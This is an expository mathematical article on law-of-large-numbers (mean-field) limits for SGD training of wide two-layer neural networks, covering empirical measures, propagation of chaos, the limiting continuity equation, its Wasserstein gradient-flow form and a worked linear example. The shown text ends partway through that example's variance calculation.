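# Law-of-large-numbers limits for stochastic gradient training of wide two-layer neural networks

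## What is being trained, and what is supposed to converge?

A two-layer neural network makes a prediction by adding up the outputs of many simple units, called hidden neurons. The standard way to train one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a random example, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and shifts every neuron's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The starting parameters and the choice of examples are both random, so two training runs of the same network end with different parameters.

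By the ordinary law of large numbers, the average of many independent dice rolls settles near 3.5. A similar result holds for wide networks. If the number of neurons and the number of training examples grow together at suitable rates, the distribution of the neurons' parameters follows nearly the same path on every run, and a deterministic equation describes that path. The ordinary law is not enough to prove this because the neurons are not independent, since each one moves in response to the error of the whole network. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2019) proves the result for a number of training steps proportional to the number of neurons, and its setting is the simplest place to start.

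### The network and its update

Let $N$ be the width, meaning the number of hidden neurons. Neuron $i$ has a vector $W^i$ of trainable numbers, its neuron parameters. In the notation of Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022), in *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, the network's output for an input $x$ is

$$g_W^N(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_*(W^i,x),$$

where $\sigma_*(W^i,x)$ is the output of one neuron. Usually $W^i$ consists of an output weight $c^i$ and a vector of input weights $w^i$, and $\sigma_*(W^i,x)=c^i\,\sigma(w^i\cdot x)$ for some fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ such as the hyperbolic tangent. If the input is a small image of 784 pixels, each neuron then has 785 parameters.

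Dividing the sum by $N$ is called mean-field scaling. At any fixed width, the factor $1/N$ can be absorbed into $\sigma_*$, as Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The choice of scaling matters when $N$ goes to infinity, because other powers of $N$ lead to different limits.

The examples $(x,y)$ come from an unknown distribution $\pi$, and the aim of training is to make the squared loss small:

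$$L(W)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-g_W^N(x))^2\big].$$

Nobody can compute the gradient of $L$ without knowing $\pi$, so SGD uses the gradient for a single example $(x_k,y_k)$ instead. By the chain rule, the derivative of $\frac12(y_k-g_W^N(x_k))^2$ with respect to $W^i$ is

$$-\big(y_k-g_W^N(x_k)\big)\cdot\frac1N\,\nabla\sigma_*(W^i,x_k).$$

The $1/N$ is there because $W^i$ appears in only one of the $N$ terms of the output, and that term has weight $1/N$. A step against this gradient with learning rate $\alpha$ gives the update

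$$W^i_{k+1}=W^i_k+\frac{\alpha}{N}\big(y_k-g^N_{W_k}(x_k)\big)\nabla\sigma_*(W^i_k,x_k).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is constant. Classical convergence proofs for SGD make the learning rate decay over time, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos remark that the factor $1/N$ replaces this decay here. The effective step size is the full coefficient, $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$.

The basic setting also makes two assumptions about randomness. At the start, the vectors $W_0^1,\dots,W_0^N$ are independent and have a common distribution $\mu_0$. During training, every step uses a fresh example, independent of all earlier ones. This second assumption defines one-pass SGD. Because the new example is independent of the current network, the average SGD step is an exact gradient step on the true loss $L$. Training that cycles through a fixed dataset loses this property after the first pass. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen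 (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, defend the assumption by arguing that training in large-scale applications visits each example at most a few times. Descours and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, call it an idealization, relevant when data are abundant or arrive as a stream.

### Two notations for the same step

Readers who move between the founding papers soon hit a confusing discrepancy. Mei and colleagues also divide the output by $N$, yet no $1/N$ appears in their update. In the symbols used above, it reads

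$$W^i_{k+1}=W^i_k+2s_k\big(y_k-g^N_{W_k}(x_k)\big)\nabla\sigma_*(W^i_k,x_k),\qquad s_k=\varepsilon\,\xi(k\varepsilon),$$

where $\xi$ is a function that lets the step size vary over training. The 2 comes from a loss without the factor $\frac12$. As for the missing $1/N$, Mei and colleagues have absorbed it into the step size, so the learning rate in the textbook sense is $Ns_k$. Setting $\xi=\frac12$ and $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$ recovers the update of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos exactly.

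Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, also multiply the gradient by the number of neurons, $N$. They interpret this as giving each neuron a mass of $1/N$. The force on each neuron also scales as $1/N$, so the two factors cancel in its acceleration.

The choice matters because a free $\varepsilon$ lets one shrink the step size and widen the network separately, whereas $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$ ties them together. In one of their simulations, Mei and colleagues used 800 neurons with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and $\xi=1$. In the other notation, this is $\alpha=0.0016$, a far smaller learning rate than one would expect from the proportional regime with $\alpha$ around 1.

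### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Suppose we swap the parameters of neurons 3 and 7. The network's output stays the same, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Each neuron's update depends on its own parameters, the current example and the network's output, but not on its index. Training the swapped network on the same examples therefore gives the same result as training the original and swapping the two neurons' parameters afterwards.

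The labels are therefore dispensable. What remains without them is a cloud of $N$ points in parameter space, and the empirical measure records it:

$$\nu_k^N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_{W_k^i},$$

where $\delta_w$ is a unit mass sitting at the point $w$. Each neuron contributes mass $1/N$ at its current position. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos note that $\nu^N_k$ is a Markov chain, which is to say that the present measure alone fixes the probabilities for the next one. Nothing relevant to future training has gone missing.

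A second advantage of the empirical measure is that it lets us compare networks of different widths, which we need to do to make sense of convergence. The parameter vectors for 1,000 and 10,000 neurons have different lengths, so we cannot directly ask whether they are close, but their empirical measures are both defined on the parameter space of a single neuron.

To get numbers out of a measure, one averages functions over it. For a smooth function $f$ of a neuron's parameters, a test function, write

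$$\langle f,\nu_k^N\rangle=\int f\,d\nu_k^N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(W_k^i).$$

With $f(c,w)=c$ this is the mean output weight. If $f$ is close to 1 in some region of parameter space and close to 0 elsewhere, it is roughly the fraction of neurons in that region. And for a fixed input $x$, the choice $f=\sigma_*(\cdot,x)$ gives the network's prediction:

$$g^N_{W_k}(x)=\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\nu_k^N\rangle.$$

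The network's prediction is therefore one of these averages, so if averages of test functions become deterministic, the prediction does too.

### What it means for the distribution to converge

In the simplest case, each neuron has one parameter, with a starting value drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If the interval is divided into four equal bins, the exact distribution puts 25% in each, but 20 neurons might split 7, 4, 3 and 6, or 35%, 20%, 15% and 30%. With $N$ neurons, the typical error in a bin's share is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/N}$, which is about 10 percentage points for 20 neurons, 1 for 2,000 and 0.1 for 200,000. As $N$ grows, the bin shares approach 25%, while the starting value of any single neuron remains as random as before.

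The measures $\nu^N$ converge weakly to $\mu$ if $\langle f,\nu^N\rangle\to\langle f,\mu\rangle$ for every bounded continuous function $f$. This condition is weak because it doesn't require $\nu^N$ to resemble $\mu$ point by point. At every width $\nu^N$ consists of isolated point masses, while $\mu$ may well have a smooth density. But a continuous $f$ takes nearly equal values at neighbouring points, so its integral against many small, closely spaced point masses can be close to its integral against a smooth density.

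At the start of training the neurons are independent, and this is the ordinary law of large numbers. The new claim is that the histogram keeps settling after the neurons have begun to influence one another. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos illustrated it with networks of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They plotted the parameters that connect the hidden layer to the output, and the histograms for the three largest widths were nearly identical. (The networks ended in a softmax, a function that turns scores into class probabilities, so the squared-loss theorem does not strictly apply to them.)

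### Why the clock runs at $k/N$

The number of training steps should grow in proportion to the width of the network. Suppose $\alpha=1$, the prediction error is about 0.5, and the gradient of a neuron's output has length about 1. In a network of 1,000 neurons, one step moves each neuron by about 0.0005. Ten steps move it by at most about 0.005, which is too little to see in a histogram. Moving it by 0.5 takes on the order of 1,000 steps, mostly in the same direction. With 100,000 neurons, it takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

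If one fixed the number of steps and let $N$ grow, the limit would stand still at $\mu_0$. The sensible clock is training time $t=k/N$, and the object of study becomes

$$\mu_t^N=\nu^N_{\lfloor Nt\rfloor},$$

the empirical measure after $Nt$ steps, rounded down. (Mei and colleagues use $t=k\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$ the two clocks differ by the constant factor $\alpha$.)

One-pass SGD uses one example per step, so $t$ units of training time require about $Nt$ examples. At width 250,000, one unit of training time requires 250,000 fresh images, more than four times as many as the MNIST training set contains. This is still far fewer than the number of parameters, because a network on 784-pixel images has 785 parameters per neuron.

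Since training is a process, the theorems concern the whole path $t\mapsto\mu^N_t$ up to a fixed time $T$, and this is a stronger statement than convergence at each separate time. Imagine a quantity that is zero except for a brief jump to 1, lasting $2/N$, at a completely random moment of each run. At any particular time one chooses in advance, the chance of catching the jump goes to zero. Yet every run contains one. Convergence of the path rules this out. For each test function $f$ and each tolerance $\delta>0$, it requires

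$$\mathbb P\Big(\sup_{0\le t\le T}\big|\langle f,\mu^N_t\rangle-\langle f,\bar\mu_t\rangle\big|>\delta\Big)\to0,$$

where $\bar\mu_t$ is the mean-field limit, the deterministic path of distributions.

The literature states this convergence in Skorokhod space, the space of paths that may jump but are continuous from the right and have a limit from the left. This space suits $\mu^N$, which stays constant between steps and jumps at each one. Descours and Lacour (2026) explain in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* that convergence there allows small distortions of time, so two paths count as close even when their jumps occur at slightly different times. Because the mean-field limit has no jumps, convergence to it in Skorokhod space is equivalent to uniform convergence up to time $T$.

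### Three tools

A martingale is a random process whose expected next increment, given the past, is zero, such as a gambler's running total in a fair game. In training, the change in $\langle f,\nu_k^N\rangle$ at one step is its expected value given the current network plus a remainder due to the particular example. The running sum of these remainders is a martingale. Its increments from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The total of 10,000 fair bets of size 1/10,000 therefore has a typical size of 1/100, whereas 10,000 steps of that size in one direction add up to 1.

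Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move mass to turn one distribution into another. For two networks of equal width, pair each neuron of the first with a neuron of the second so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible; that minimum is the distance $\mathcal W_1$. In general,

$$\mathcal W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf\,\mathbb E\,|X-Y|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a random $X$ with distribution $\mu$ and a random $Y$ with distribution $\nu$. The distance $\mathcal W_1$ also equals the largest gap $|\langle f,\mu\rangle-\langle f,\nu\rangle|$ over all functions $f$ whose slope never exceeds 1, so a bound on it controls all those test functions together. It is stricter than weak convergence about outliers. Put $N-1$ neurons at 0 and one neuron at $N$. The stray has mass only $1/N$ and the measures converge weakly to a unit mass at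 0, but the distance $\mathcal W_1$ from that limit is 1 for every $N$. Proofs in Wasserstein distance therefore need some control over how large the parameters can get.

Grönwall's inequality handles errors that feed on themselves. If a quantity $u$ satisfies

$$u(t)\le a+b\int_0^t u(s)\,ds\qquad\text{for all }t\le T,$$

with constants $a,b\ge0$, then $u(t)\le a\,e^{bt}$. The version for discrete steps is easy to see directly: an error that grows by a factor of at most $1+b/N$ per step has grown by at most $(1+b/N)^{Nt}\le e^{bt}$ after $Nt$ steps, and this bound does not depend on $N$. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use it first to show that the output weights cannot run away. Larger output weights permit larger prediction errors, which cause larger updates, which can make the weights larger again; over a fixed training time the inequality caps the result. The price is the exponential in $t$,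 harmless for a fixed $T$ and much less so for long training.

### Where the idea comes from

None of this machinery was new in 2018. Chaintron and Diez (2021), in *Propagation of chaos*, trace it to Boltzmann's nineteenth-century model of a gas as a myriad of particles, which Mark Kac and later Henry McKean put into proper mathematical form in the middle of the twentieth century. Kac's term "propagation of chaos" describes particles that start out independent: any fixed number of them become independent again, at every later time, as the total number goes to infinity. For systems in which labels do not matter, this is equivalent to convergence of the empirical measure to a deterministic one. The standard reference is a set of lectures by Alain-Sol Sznitman, published as Sznitman (1991), *Topics in propagation of chaos*. Guérin (2026), in *Stochastic interacting particle systems*, presents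 the "laboratory example" from those lectures, a model due to McKean:

$$dX^i_t=\sqrt2\,dB^i_t+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N b(X_t^i,X_t^j)\,dt.$$

Each particle jitters under its own independent noise $B^i$ and drifts under the average influence of all the others. Neurons fit the same mould. Averaged over the random example, the SGD step of neuron $i$ is $\alpha/N$ times

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[y\,\nabla\sigma_*(W^i,x)\big]-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\mathbb E_\pi\big[\sigma_*(W^j,x)\,\nabla\sigma_*(W^i,x)\big].$$

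The first term pulls the neuron towards the data, and the second is an average of pairwise interactions, just as in McKean's model.

Four groups worked this out for neural networks in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved limits for SGD itself. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos did so separately, in a paper that first circulated that year. Chizat and Bach studied an idealized version with exact gradients and continuous time, mainly as a step towards showing that training can reach a global minimum. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden used formal asymptotic arguments to derive both the limit and the fluctuations around it, and they expected that others could make these arguments rigorous.

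The analogy with McKean's particles breaks down at the source of the noise. Each of his particles has its own noise, which averages out over many particles. In SGD, a single example moves all $N$ neurons at once, so averaging across neurons doesn't remove the noise it introduces. That noise averages out over time instead, because each example has an effect of order $1/N$ and training uses roughly $N$ independent examples.

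## Why does the distribution of neurons follow a deterministic path?

Every SGD step depends on a randomly drawn example, so the average $\langle f,\nu^N_k\rangle$ of a test function changes randomly at each step. We can see why this randomness fades over a whole training run by splitting the change in a single step into parts of different sizes.

### One step in three parts

Take a smooth $f$ with bounded first and second derivatives. In step $k$, neuron $i$ moves by

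$$\Delta^i_k=\frac{\alpha}{N}\big(y_k-g^N_{W_k}(x_k)\big)\nabla\sigma_*(W^i_k,x_k),$$

and a Taylor expansion to second order gives

$$f(W^i_{k+1})-f(W^i_k)=\nabla f(W^i_k)\cdot\Delta^i_k+\tfrac12\,(\Delta_k^i)^{\top}\,\nabla^2f(\widehat W^i_k)\,\Delta^i_k,$$

where $\widehat W^i_k$ is some point on the segment between the neuron's old and new positions. Now average over the neurons. The prediction error is the same for all of them, so it comes out of the sum:

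$$\langle f,\nu^N_{k+1}\rangle-\langle f,\nu^N_k\rangle=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,Q(x_k,y_k;\nu_k^N)+R_k,$$

$$Q(x,y;\nu)=\big(y-\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\nu\rangle\big)\,\big\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\,\nu\big\rangle.$$

The first factor of $Q$ is the network's error on the example. The second is the rate at which the average of $f$ would change if every neuron moved so as to raise its own output on $x$. For example, if $f$ returns the output weight $c$ of a neuron $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, the second factor is the average of $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ over the hidden layer.

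The example $(x_k,y_k)$ is the only new randomness in the step. Averaging over it separates the expected change from the rest:

$$D_k=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q(x,y;\nu^N_k)\big],\qquad M_k=\frac{\alpha}{N}\,Q(x_k,y_k;\nu^N_k)-D_k.$$

So the change in $\langle f,\nu^N_k\rangle$ is $D_k+M_k+R_k$, a decomposition that both Sirignano and Spiliopoulos and Descours and colleagues use.

The drift $D_k$ depends on the network only through the current distribution $\nu^N_k$, which is therefore enough to determine where it is heading. This property makes a limit equation possible.

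One-pass SGD draws a fresh example at every step, so $M_k$ has mean zero given the past, and the running sum of the $M_k$ is a martingale.

The remainder $R_k$ comes from the second-order term. Each neuron moves a distance of order $1/N$, so $R_k$ is of order $1/N^2$.

### Adding up the steps

Up to training time $t$ there are about $Nt$ steps. The drifts $D_k$ each have size $1/N$ and accumulate to order 1. The remainders add up to at most order $Nt\cdot N^{-2}=t/N$. A single $M_k$ is typically as large as a single $D_k$, but the $M_k$ largely cancel because each has mean zero given the past, and their sum is of order $1/\sqrt N$ (the next section derives this bound).

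The sum of the drifts is already an integral. Since $\mu^N_s$ stays constant between steps, $1/N$ times a function of it equals the integral of that function over a time interval of length $1/N$. Only the interval after the last completed step is left over, and it contributes at most order $1/N$. Hence

$$\langle f,\mu^N_t\rangle=\langle f,\mu^N_0\rangle+\alpha\int_0^t\mathbb E_\pi\big[Q(x,y;\mu^N_s)\big]\,ds+M^N_t+O(1/N),$$

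where $M^N_t$ is the sum of the $M_k$. At the start, $\langle f,\mu_0^N\rangle$ approaches $\langle f,\mu_0\rangle$ by the ordinary law of large numbers. Letting the last two terms vanish and writing out $Q$ leaves the measure equation of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, here for a general neuron $\sigma_*$:

$$\langle f,\bar\mu_t-\mu_0\rangle=\alpha\int_0^t\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-g_s(x))\,\langle\nabla\sigma_*(\cdot,x)\cdot\nabla f,\,\bar\mu_s\rangle\big]\,ds,\qquad g_s(x)=\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\bar\mu_s\rangle.$$

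It has to hold for every test function $f$ and every time $t$. No example $(x_k,y_k)$ appears in it, and neither does $N$.

The limit doesn't depend on the batch size either. Descours and colleagues allow each step to average the gradient over several fresh examples. This makes $M_k$ smaller but doesn't change $D_k$, so networks trained with batches of 1 and 100 have the same limit.

Dropping the small terms is not yet a proof, because an equation with a small disturbance could have solutions far from those of the undisturbed equation, or the undisturbed equation could have several solutions. A later section shows how the proofs rule out both possibilities.

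### Why no shorter description will do

One might hope to follow only the network's predictions and forget about the neurons. Choosing $f=\sigma_*(\cdot,x')$ in the measure equation gives the limiting prediction $g_t(x')=\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x'),\bar\mu_t\rangle$ at an input $x'$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g_t(x')=\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-g_t(x))\,K_t(x,x')\big],\qquad K_t(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla\sigma_*(\cdot,x)\cdot\nabla\sigma_*(\cdot,x'),\bar\mu_t\big\rangle.$$

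An error at $x$ changes the prediction at $x'$ in proportion to $K_t(x,x')$, which measures how far the two inputs pull the neurons in the same direction. But $K_t$ is an average over the neurons, so it changes as they move. Its equation contains further averages, and in general the equations for those averages keep introducing new ones. The equation for the full distribution $\bar\mu_t$ has no other unknowns, but it is nonlinear because $\bar\mu_s$ occurs twice inside the integral, once in the error and once in the average over neurons that respond to the error.

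### The density form

The measure equation becomes easier to picture with the help of a function that Mei and colleagues call $\Psi$:

$$\Psi(w;\mu)=-\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\big(y-\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\mu\rangle\big)\,\sigma_*(w,x)\big].$$

Suppose one adds a neuron of tiny mass $\lambda$ at position $w$ and leaves everything else alone. To first order, the population loss changes by $\lambda\Psi(w;\mu)$. So $\Psi$ is low at positions where an extra neuron would help, because its output tends to have the same sign as the current error. (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use the same function with the opposite sign.)

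In terms of $\Psi$, the measure equation reads

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle f,\bar\mu_t\rangle=-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\Psi(\cdot\,;\bar\mu_t),\,\bar\mu_t\big\rangle.$$

If $\bar\mu_t$ has a density $p(t,w)$ that vanishes at infinity, integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to the other factors. Since the result holds for every $f$, the density satisfies

$$\partial_tp=\alpha\,\operatorname{div}\big(p\,\nabla\Psi(\cdot\,;p)\big).$$

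This is a continuity equation, the kind that describes a fluid whose mass neither appears nor disappears. Its velocity field is $u=-\alpha\nabla\Psi$. With a single parameter per neuron, the mass in an interval $[a,b]$ changes only by what flows across the two ends:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_a^bp\,dw=p(a)\,u(a)-p(b)\,u(b).$$

Unlike water in a fixed channel, this fluid makes its own current, since $\Psi$ depends on the whole of $p$.

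The density form is the one to solve on a computer, but if each neuron has hundreds of parameters, the equation has hundreds of dimensions. Symmetry can reduce that number. Mei and colleagues trained networks to distinguish inputs from two Gaussian distributions in 40 dimensions, both centred at zero but one with a larger spread. Rotating the inputs does not change this problem. If the initial distribution of neurons is also unchanged by rotation, the limiting distribution stays that way during training, and only the distribution of the lengths $\|w\|$ has to be found. This requires solving an equation in just one dimension, and its numerical solution closely matched the histograms from an SGD run with 800 neurons. The reduction works only in the limit, because a finite set of neurons cannot be unchanged by every rotation unless all of them are at the origin.

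The measure form is the more general of the two because it also covers point masses, which represent finite networks. Chizat and Bach conclude from this that when training uses exact gradients in continuous time, the empirical measure of a finite network of any width solves the limit equation exactly. A network with 50 neurons then differs from one with infinitely many only in its starting distribution. SGD runs therefore deviate from the limit because of the random initialization, the random examples and the discrete steps, rather than finite width itself.

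### One neuron in a field made by all

A third way to write the limit follows a single neuron. Let $Z_t$ be its position, and let it move with the fluid:

$$\frac{dZ_t}{dt}=-\alpha\,\nabla\Psi(Z_t;\bar\mu_t),\qquad Z_0\sim\mu_0,\qquad\bar\mu_t=\text{the distribution of }Z_t.$$

The chain rule recovers the measure equation from this: differentiate $f(Z_t)$ and take the expectation.

Only the starting point $Z_0$ is random. Once it is drawn, the neuron follows a fixed curve. Each other neuron contributes a share of $1/N$ to the prediction, so its individual influence vanishes as $N \to \infty$ and only the neurons' combined field remains.

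The neuron's motion depends on $\bar\mu_t$, which is itself found from that motion. To solve for both, one can guess a path of distributions, compute the field it creates, let neurons starting from $\mu_0$ drift in that field, and record the path of their distribution. The guess is a solution if the recorded path matches it. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that there is only one solution.

Little of this is specific to neural networks. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) contains a general theorem for particles that take small steps under a bounded drift and zero-mean noise. The drift may depend on a particle's position and on the distribution of all particles, as long as it changes at most in proportion to changes in either. If the noise terms are small enough, the particles converge to the one-particle dynamics as the number of particles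 grows and the step size shrinks.

Networks need a random start because two neurons at the same position are moved by the same field and never separate. If $\mu_0$ is a single point mass, $\bar\mu_t$ remains a single point mass, and the infinitely wide network can represent only the functions that a single neuron can.

### The theorem and its corollary

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos treat neurons of the form $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ under three assumptions:

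- The function $\sigma$ is bounded and twice continuously differentiable, with bounded derivatives.
- The examples are independent draws from $\pi$, and $\mathbb E\|x\|^4$ and $\mathbb E|y|^4$ are finite.
- The starting parameters of the neurons are independent draws from $\mu_0$, with $\mathbb E\|w\|^4$ finite and $\mathbb E\,e^{q|c|}$ finite for some $q>0$.

**Theorem.** For every fixed $T$, the path $\mu^N$ on $[0,T]$ converges in probability in Skorokhod space to a deterministic path $\bar\mu$, which is the unique solution of the measure equation with initial value $\mu_0$.

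The hyperbolic tangent meets the condition on $\sigma$. The rectified linear unit $\max(0,u)$, which is very common in practice, fails it because it is unbounded and has a kink at zero. Gaussian starting parameters are allowed.

Other versions of the theorem differ in their assumptions and conclusions. Descours and colleagues require $\sigma_*$ and all its derivatives to be bounded, which rules out a freely trained output weight $c$, since $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ is unbounded in $c$. With this restriction, they prove convergence in a Wasserstein distance. They also require the starting parameters to have high finite moments, up to order 12,624 for neurons with 785 parameters. Every Gaussian meets this condition, and they remark that a much lower order would suffice. Mei and colleagues also assume that $\sigma_*$ is bounded. Their theorem leaves the step size free and gives explicit error bounds,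 which later sections discuss.

**Corollary (propagation of chaos).** Fix a number $r$ of neurons. As $N\to\infty$, their parameters at training time $t$ become independent, each with distribution $\bar\mu_t$. In symbols, for bounded smooth functions $f_1,\dots,f_r$,

$$\mathbb E\big[f_1(W^1_{\lfloor Nt\rfloor})\cdots f_r(W^r_{\lfloor Nt\rfloor})\big]\to\prod_{j=1}^r\langle f_j,\bar\mu_t\rangle.$$

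For two neurons this takes one line. Labels do not matter, so all pairs of distinct neurons have the same joint distribution. Multiplying out the two averages and dropping the time index gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\langle f_1,\nu^N\rangle\langle f_2,\nu^N\rangle\big]=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\mathbb E\big[f_1(W^1)f_2(W^2)\big]+\frac1N\,\mathbb E\big[f_1(W^1)f_2(W^1)\big].$$

By the theorem, both averages on the left converge to constants, so the left side tends to $\langle f_1,\bar\mu_t\rangle\langle f_2,\bar\mu_t\rangle$. The last term vanishes, and the claim follows.

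If we pick neurons 3 and 7 before training a very wide network, where neuron 3 ends up gives almost no information about the final position of neuron 7. Both final positions are still random because the neurons started at random places. The corollary does not extend to all $N$ neurons at once, because many tiny dependencies can add up, as the example at the end of this section shows.

### The limit goes downhill

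The population loss depends on the network only through its predictions, so it makes sense for any distribution of neurons:

$$\bar L(\mu)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\mu\rangle)^2\big].$$

Differentiating along the limit path and inserting the equation for $g_t$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bar L(\bar\mu_t)=-\alpha\int\|\nabla\Psi(w;\bar\mu_t)\|^2\,\bar\mu_t(dw)\le0,$$

which is the formula of Mei and colleagues in the present notation. A single SGD step can easily make the population loss worse, if the example it uses is misleading. In the limit these setbacks vanish and the loss never rises.

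The path does more than avoid going uphill. It is a gradient flow, meaning that it descends as steeply as possible for a particular notion of distance. For an ordinary function $F$ of a vector $w$, a small gradient step of length $\tau$ approximately solves a compromise between lowering $F$ and staying close:

$$w_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_w\Big\{F(w)+\frac{1}{2\tau}\|w-w_t\|^2\Big\}.$$

The limit satisfies the same relation with distributions in place of vectors and the Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W_2$ in place of the ordinary one:

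$$\bar\mu_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\mu\Big\{\bar L(\mu)+\frac{1}{2\alpha\tau}\mathcal W_2(\mu,\bar\mu_t)^2\Big\}.$$

SGD changes the distribution of neurons by moving them, so we measure the change with Wasserstein distance. If each of $N$ neurons makes a small move $\Delta^i$, and no two of them sit at the same place, the squared distance between the old and new empirical measures is $\frac1N\sum_i\|\Delta^i\|^2$. Up to the factor $1/N$, this is the squared length of the full parameter update. The Wasserstein gradient flow is therefore plain gradient descent on the neurons, described through their distribution instead of through individually labeled neurons.

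### Why a convex loss is not enough

The loss of a neural network need not be convex in the neurons' parameters, and descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss is, however, convex in the distribution $\mu$, because the prediction $\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\mu\rangle$ is linear in $\mu$ and the square of a linear expression is convex. This convexity does not guarantee that the limit reaches a global minimum, and a small invented example shows why.

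Suppose each neuron has one parameter $w$ and ignores the input, so its output is $h(w)$ for some smooth bounded function $h$. The label is always 1. Let $h$ have a peak of height 0.2 at $w=-1$, a valley at $w=0$, and a peak of height 1 at $w=1$, and let it decrease outward from both peaks. The loss is $\frac12(1-\langle h,\mu\rangle)^2$, which is zero when all neurons have $w=1$.

If all neurons start to the left of the valley, the prediction is too low, so they all climb to the low peak. There the prediction is 0.2, the loss is 0.32, and the slope of $h$ is zero, so the neurons stop moving. If 10% of them could jump to the high peak, the prediction would rise to 0.28 and the loss would fall to about 0.26. Convexity guarantees that mixing in a better distribution lowers the loss in this way. But mixing reduces the mass in one place and increases it in another, whereas a neuron has to pass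 through the points in between. To reach $w=1$, it would first have to go down into the valley, where its output is lower and the loss higher.

Spreading the neurons out more at the start helps only partly. If half of them start on each side of the valley, each half climbs the peak on its side and the prediction settles at 0.6. The share on each side never changes. Mei and colleagues explain the general principle by comparing the neurons to a gas. Gas particles cannot move discontinuously, so mass is conserved locally as well as in total. As long as the neurons occupy two separate regions, the mass in each region stays constant.

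A distribution is stationary if $\nabla\Psi=0$ at every position that neurons occupy. A global minimizer must satisfy the stronger condition that $\Psi$ equals its minimum over the whole parameter space at every occupied position. In the example, $\Psi(w;\mu)=-(1-\langle h,\mu\rangle)\,h(w)$, which is flat at the low peak but lower at the high one, where there are no neurons.

Mei and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best loss a network of width $N$ can attain is within a constant times $1/N$ of the best loss over all distributions. A wide network therefore has some arrangement of neurons that nearly attains the best loss, but the flow may not reach it.

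They also built a case in which real SGD fails in this way. The task was again to tell apart two centred Gaussians of different spread, now in 320 dimensions and with 800 neurons, using an activation function that dipped before it rose. SGD was run from two starting distributions that differed only in their width, and it settled at a low loss from one and a high loss from the other. The limit equation tracked both runs well, including the one that failed. A later section covers what more can be said about global minima under further conditions on the neurons and the starting distribution.

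### A case solved by hand

For one simple network, every quantity in this section can be computed exactly. Let $\sigma_*(w,x)=wx$, where each neuron has a single real weight $w$. The input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is $y=x+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ is independent of $x$ and has mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The initial weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $v$. The theorem does not cover this example because $\sigma_*$ is unbounded, so the calculation cannot rely on it.

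The network's prediction is $m_kx$, where $m_k$ is the mean of the $N$ parameters after $k$ steps. Its error on an example is $(1-m_k)x_k+\eta_k$, and the gradient of each neuron's output is $x_k$. Since $x_k^2=1$, the update is

$$W^i_{k+1}=W^i_k+\frac{\alpha}{N}\big(1-m_k+\zeta_k\big),\qquad\zeta_k=\eta_kx_k,$$

where $\zeta_k$ has mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The right-hand increment is the same for every $i$, so all neurons shift by the same amount and the shape of the cloud never changes. For $f(w)=w$, the drift is $\frac\alpha N(1-m_k)$, the zero-mean part is $\frac\alpha N\zeta_k$, and there is no remainder because $f$ is linear.

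In the limit the noise drops out, and the mean obeys

$$m'(t)=\alpha\,(1-m(t)),\qquad m(0)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m(t)=1-e^{-\alpha t}.$$

The limit distribution $\bar\mu_t$ is $\mu_0$ shifted to the right by $m(t)$. Its loss is $\frac12[(1-m)^2+s^2]$, which falls towards $s^2/2$, the loss from label noise, which no network of this form can remove. Any distribution with mean 1 attains this minimum, and the flow approaches the one with the same shape as $\mu_0$.

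At finite width, averaging the update over the neurons gives

$$m_{k+1}=\Big(1-\frac\alpha N\Big)m_k+\frac\alpha N+\frac\alpha N\,\zeta_k.$$

Taking expectations and iterating from $\mathbb E[m_0]=0$ yields the exact mean,

$$\mathbb E[m_k]=1-\Big(1-\frac\alpha N\Big)^k.$$

For the variance, $\zeta_k$ is independent of $m_k$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(m_{k+1})=\Big(1-\frac\alpha N\Big)^2\operatorname{Var}(m_k)+\frac{\alpha^2s^2}{N^2},\qquad\operatorname{Var}(m_0)=\frac vN.$$

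Summing the geometric series and writing $\rho=(1-\alpha/N)^2$,

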